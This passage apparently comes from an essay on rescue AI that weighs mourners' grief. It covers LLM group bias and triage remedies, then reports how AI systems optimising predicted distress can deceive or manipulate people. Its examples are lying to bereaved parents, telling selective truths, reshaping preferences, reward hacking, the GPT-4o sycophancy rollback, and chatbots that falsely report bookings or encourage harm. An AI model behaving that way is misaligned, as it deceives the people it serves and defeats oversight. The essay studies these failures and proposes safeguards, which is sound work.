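The small model Llama 3.1 8B predicted stronger feelings when both people belonged to the same group. With the standard prompt, the gap was 1.73 for race and ethnicity, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. For the larger 70B version, the gaps were 0.66, 0.33 and −0.19, and the last was no bigger than chance would produce. These gaps are in standard deviations of the average scores for different pairs of groups, not points on the 100-point scale, so even a gap of 2 could mean a small difference in predicted sadness.

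A rescue robot wouldn't normally take on a white or Christian identity, so its engineers could avoid much of this problem by not giving the model one. That may not be enough, because Hou and colleagues also found that the smaller model predicted weaker feelings for minority groups overall. If a robot used such a model to add up grief, it could undervalue a Black child because it underestimated her mother's pain. Both Llama models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

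Whether engineers should reproduce, correct or ignore these patterns depends on what the prediction is for. If the robot needs to know how a mother will feel, a lower estimate for a minority mother with the same grief is an error, and engineers should correct it against reports from bereaved mothers in each group. If the robot is predicting how much the public will care, the lower figure may be accurate, in which case correcting it would make the prediction wrong. But reproducing it would mean choosing who lives on the basis of prejudice. Dworkin's argument is then a good reason to leave the public's feelings out of the choice, however well a model predicts them.

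Engineers could equalise the estimates for two groups by raising the lower one or reducing the higher one. Both corrections lead to the same choice between two victims, but they can lead to different choices when the robot compares a death with an injury or a delay.

### Three remedies for the isolated patient

Designers could count only the people who need the bed or the rescue. They could add the same amount of grief to every death. Or they could consider feelings only when the claims are otherwise equal.

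The table compares these remedies with a rule that counts each person's actual mourners. Each mourner's grief counts as a fifth of a death, and the standard amount is set at nine mourners, so every death counts as 2.8 under that remedy. In the last column, a car must choose between a 10% chance of killing someone and a 20% chance of causing a serious injury that counts as 0.6 of a death. The calculation leaves out relatives' distress about the injury.

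| Rule | Both patients have a 45% chance | Isolated patient has 45%, the other 30% | Which risk the car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each person's mourners | Treats the patient with relatives | Treats the patient with relatives | The death if the victim would have no mourners, the injury if there would be nine |
| Count only people directly affected | Tie | Treats the isolated patient | The death |
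| Add a standard amount of grief | Tie | Treats the isolated patient | The injury |
| Use feelings to break ties | Treats the patient with relatives | Treats the isolated patient | The death |

The isolated-patient problem extends to the car in the first row, which would spare someone with nine relatives a 10% risk of death but impose the same risk on someone with none. Rules that forbid crash software from using personal characteristics would probably prohibit this, but hospitals and rescue services may not have such rules.

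A standard amount of grief never changes a choice between deaths, because it multiplies every life by the same number, but it can change a choice between a death and something else. In the last column, the figure for the risk of death rises from 0.10 to 0.28, well above the 0.12 for the injury. The injury would reach only about 0.18 even if relatives' distress added 48% to it, which is the highest estimate from the meningitis research.

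This rule counts grief for a man even if nobody would mourn him, and critics could object to that. But governments commonly do something similar when they apply one value of a statistical life to rich and poor people alike. The standard amount is based on the fact that deaths usually hurt families, and no patient has to prove that somebody loves him. A public body could set the amount using studies of bereaved people.

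The isolated man would still lose every tie if relatives' feelings were used only as a tie-breaker, which seems the most modest remedy. Many emergency departments sort patients into only five levels of urgency, so ties are common and a tie-breaker could decide a large share of cases. A coin toss would be fairer, because the two patients' needs are the same and having relatives doesn't make anyone need a bed more. Dworkin wouldn't toss a coin between a dying child and one whom the same disease only made uncomfortable, but that is because their needs differ.

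Counting only the people directly affected protects the isolated patient, but it leaves out the six-year-old who depends on her mother. A designer could make an exception by counting the child's loss of care as, say, a quarter of a death. To be chosen over the mother, a childless patient would then need a chance of survival more than 1.25 times hers. This may be acceptable if the state can't look after orphans properly, but it is hard to defend otherwise.

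Under all three remedies, the robot at the river goes to Spooner because his chance of survival is much better. He has so little family that he is almost the isolated patient himself.

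## Reducing distress without reducing harm

The combination rules above treat grief as something a robot estimates but can't alter. That assumption fails once a system can talk to families, affect what they learn, or take actions that its feeling predictor misjudges. If designers reward the system for low predicted distress, it can earn that reward without reducing the number of deaths.

### Four ways to lower the score

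Suppose the rescue robot has saved Spooner, the girl has drowned, and the robot has to tell her parents. If it falsely says that she was already dead when it reached the river, the parents will grieve, but they won't learn that it swam to the other car. An accurate predictor would forecast less anger from the lie than from the truth, so the lie would score better.

The robot could instead tell only reassuring truths. It might say that her chance of survival was just 11% and that it acted within seconds, but leave out that it never tried to reach her.

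An AI could also change how the parents feel about what they know. Over the following months, a chatbot could persuade them that nobody was to blame and that they should stop thinking about their daughter. Such influence isn't always bad, since grief counsellors also help people suffer less. But the parents might have rejected it if someone had described it beforehand, and it wouldn't help the next child in the river.

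These methods would work even with a perfect predictor, because the parents really would feel less distress. A system can also exploit a predictor's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues trained their video models on silent clips, so screams couldn't affect the predictions. Once the girl's car had sunk, the camera would show only a calm river. A robot that compared predicted reactions to footage of each outcome might favour the one in which the victim disappears from view.

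*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a harmless case of this in a model that learned to recognise emotions. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so naming more emotions carried no penalty and made a match with the right answer more likely. The model began to produce long lists of emotion words, so the researchers added a penalty for length. Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring method.

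None of this requires an intention to deceive. The system only has to try several actions and keep the ones that score best.

### When a system can change the feelings it counts

A simple formula shows where the problem comes from:

total distress = number of deaths × distress per death

Suppose a city expects ten drownings a year and can afford one of two programmes. It could pay for more patrols, or for a campaign that persuades bereaved families that the deaths were unavoidable. These figures are made up:

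| Programme | Deaths | Distress per death | Total distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| More patrols | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Persuasion campaign | 10 | 50 | 500 |

The campaign lowers the distress per death, so a system that minimises total distress chooses it over the patrols, even though four more people drown each year. If distress per death were fixed at 100, the system could reduce total distress only by preventing deaths.

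Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a more general version. They score each action by how a person would judge it in their current state of mind:

total reward = R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + R(a₃, θ₃) + …

Here a₁ is the system's first action, and θ₁ is the person's state of mind at that point, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. R is how good the action seems to someone in that state. The first action can affect θ₂, the person's next state of mind, so a system can raise its later scores by changing the state of mind of the person who gives them.

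In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Bob would never have wanted this before he was converted, but he would always want it afterward. The formula can't determine which Bob is right, because the same numbers could describe a patient who dreads her first therapy session and later values the treatment.

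Planning fewer steps ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the system less later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how recommendations change what people like. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point more strongly than one that considered only immediate engagement. The researchers also trained a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences away from how they would have changed under random recommendations. On their measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. Because the users were simulated,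 the figures don't measure how much real recommenders change people.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and quickly withdrew it because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

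OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response. It finished the release on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

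A thumbs-up measures approval, not relief from distress. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the case can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It does show that a company can judge a worse model to be better because users react well to it.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users eventually tire of. But as Bob's example shows, looking further ahead can also give an AI more reason to change what satisfies people.

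### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Experiments can separate causes that OpenAI's update combined. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations rated especially good or bad. Other LLMs played the users and rated the conversations.

The chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. It learned to respond to a failed booking tool by telling users that the booking had succeeded, or by talking them out of the trip. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, the chatbot left out the bad consequences. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use, violence and theft if users wanted encouragement.

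In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their profiles and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the experiment to 11 models and set the share of vulnerable users at half. In therapy conversations, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (the correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84). When users asked for advice about trying something harmful, larger models exploited them more (0.81). Some safe replies in the therapy conversations also earned high ratings, so a reward based on people's reactions doesn't always favour harm.

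The experiment closest to a feeling predictor uses a reward developed by Tencent researchers. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had an LLM play a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden goal. The simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the final score became the chatbot's reward. Training on this reward raised a small model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. Wang and colleagues hoped that deriving each emotion score through explicit reasoning would limit reward hacking.

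But 24.6% of the simulated users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied that share from 0% to 50% and trained new versions of the model. They tested these versions on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged half the posters to be at fault.

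Before this training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left that figure about the same, and each additional ten percentage points of such users raised it by three to four points. Asking for honesty hardly reduced the increase. Across the versions trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seeking users, the figure rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

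The model could still tell people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it learned to reassure both groups more often because it usually couldn't identify which simulated users wanted validation. When Zhang and colleagues stated the users' goals during training, the model learned to reassure validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that warmer models were less accurate and more sycophantic. But the kind tone may not be the cause. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained models on the same kind of conversations without making them warmer, and found similar or larger losses. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result that the emotion reward did little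 harm when none of the users wanted validation. Tone matters less than whether people's good feelings depend on hearing something false.

### From chatbots to rescues

The experiments used simulated users and mostly small models, LLMs judged most of the results, and none of the cases were life-and-death. The experiments show that training a model on people's reactions can improve those reactions while making the model serve people worse, but not how often this would happen in an emergency service.

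The film's robot has little opportunity to game its score during the rescue, because it can only swim to one car or the other. The risk of gaming is greater for a system that also reports to families, or that developers keep retraining on families' reactions.

An LLM that advises someone about a dying parent's treatment would be closer to the experiments. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models with users who were about to make premature decisions. The models' average endorsement score rose from 27.9 when the user sounded neutral to 41.8 when the user sounded distressed, although Claude Opus showed no clear increase. People deciding on a parent's treatment are often distressed, so a model might endorse their decisions more readily too. The test doesn't show that training on feelings caused the increase.

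### Would a fully informed parent object?

Designers could have the system predict what the parents would feel if they knew everything, including what the robot could have done and how it had tried to influence them. The system would then gain nothing by hiding facts or telling them selectively. In the city example, informed families would know that patrols could have saved four people. If their distress stayed at 100 per death, total distress would be 1,000 with the campaign and 600 with the patrols, so the system would choose the patrols.

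This test doesn't deal as well with changed feelings. A converted Bob could know exactly how the system had changed him and still approve. Designers would have to decide whether to consult the informed parent as she was before the chatbot influenced her or after. The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare include satisfying a "correct" version of the person, and they point out that choosing that version takes a value judgement. They also propose allowing only actions that every version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing. No action meets that condition in Bob's case, so the system would have to do nothing.

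The prediction is also hard to check, because no real parent knows everything. Researchers could come closer to checking it by interviewing parents who had learned what happened from an independent investigation.

A system that counted only informed feelings would have no reason to break bad news gently. The parents might not want to hear about their daughter's last minutes, but the system would consider only how they would feel if they already knew everything. Designers could use informed feelings to choose whom to rescue and the parents' actual feelings to decide how to break the news.

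### A separate limit on physical harm

The system could first reject any option that causes more deaths than necessary, then choose the least distressing of those that remain. This would rule out the persuasion campaign, however much comfort it gave. The robot at the river would go to Spooner. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a similar structure for software that responds to users' emotions, with explicit safety constraints alongside the reward. The paper offers only a plan for testing this in simulation.

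A limit on deaths doesn't stop the robot from lying to the parents afterwards. Designers could add a limit on lying, but the system may find another tactic they didn't rule out. When Williams and colleagues used another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising unwarranted reassurance, but the results varied between training runs.

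The limit also depends on an honest count of harm. If that count comes from the robot's own reports, the robot could hide a death from the family and also keep it from counting toward the limit.

### A predictor fixed in advance

If engineers freeze the feeling predictor before the system acts, the system can't directly improve its score by changing people's feelings. In the city example, each death would still count as 100 after the campaign, so the system would choose the patrols.

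Following a person's original preferences protects them only partly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that follows his original wish encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him even after he has changed his mind for good reason.

A fixed predictor's mistakes also persist. The ETHICS model that gave everyone's death a higher score than a severe car accident would still do so, and a system with many possible actions could find and exploit such errors. Engineers could correct the predictor at set times, using reports from people the system had not influenced, but such people may be hard to find once most families use the system.

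### Checking what actually happened

Independent auditors could compare the system's scores with coroners' records and interviews. Ten drownings would mean the campaign had failed, even if every family felt better. To judge a single rescue, the auditors would also need the robot's survival estimates, stored where neither the robot nor its owner could change them.

General tests are a poor substitute for tests of specific situations. Williams and colleagues found that their most harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved those scores but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing cases where the person is at fault separately from cases where they aren't, and including requests for honesty.

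Audits can easily miss rare harm. If a system misled 2% of families, a random check of 50 cases would include none of them 36% of the time. Auditors would need to check about 150 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Most deaths would already have happened by the time auditors found them, and someone would still have to act on the findings. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.
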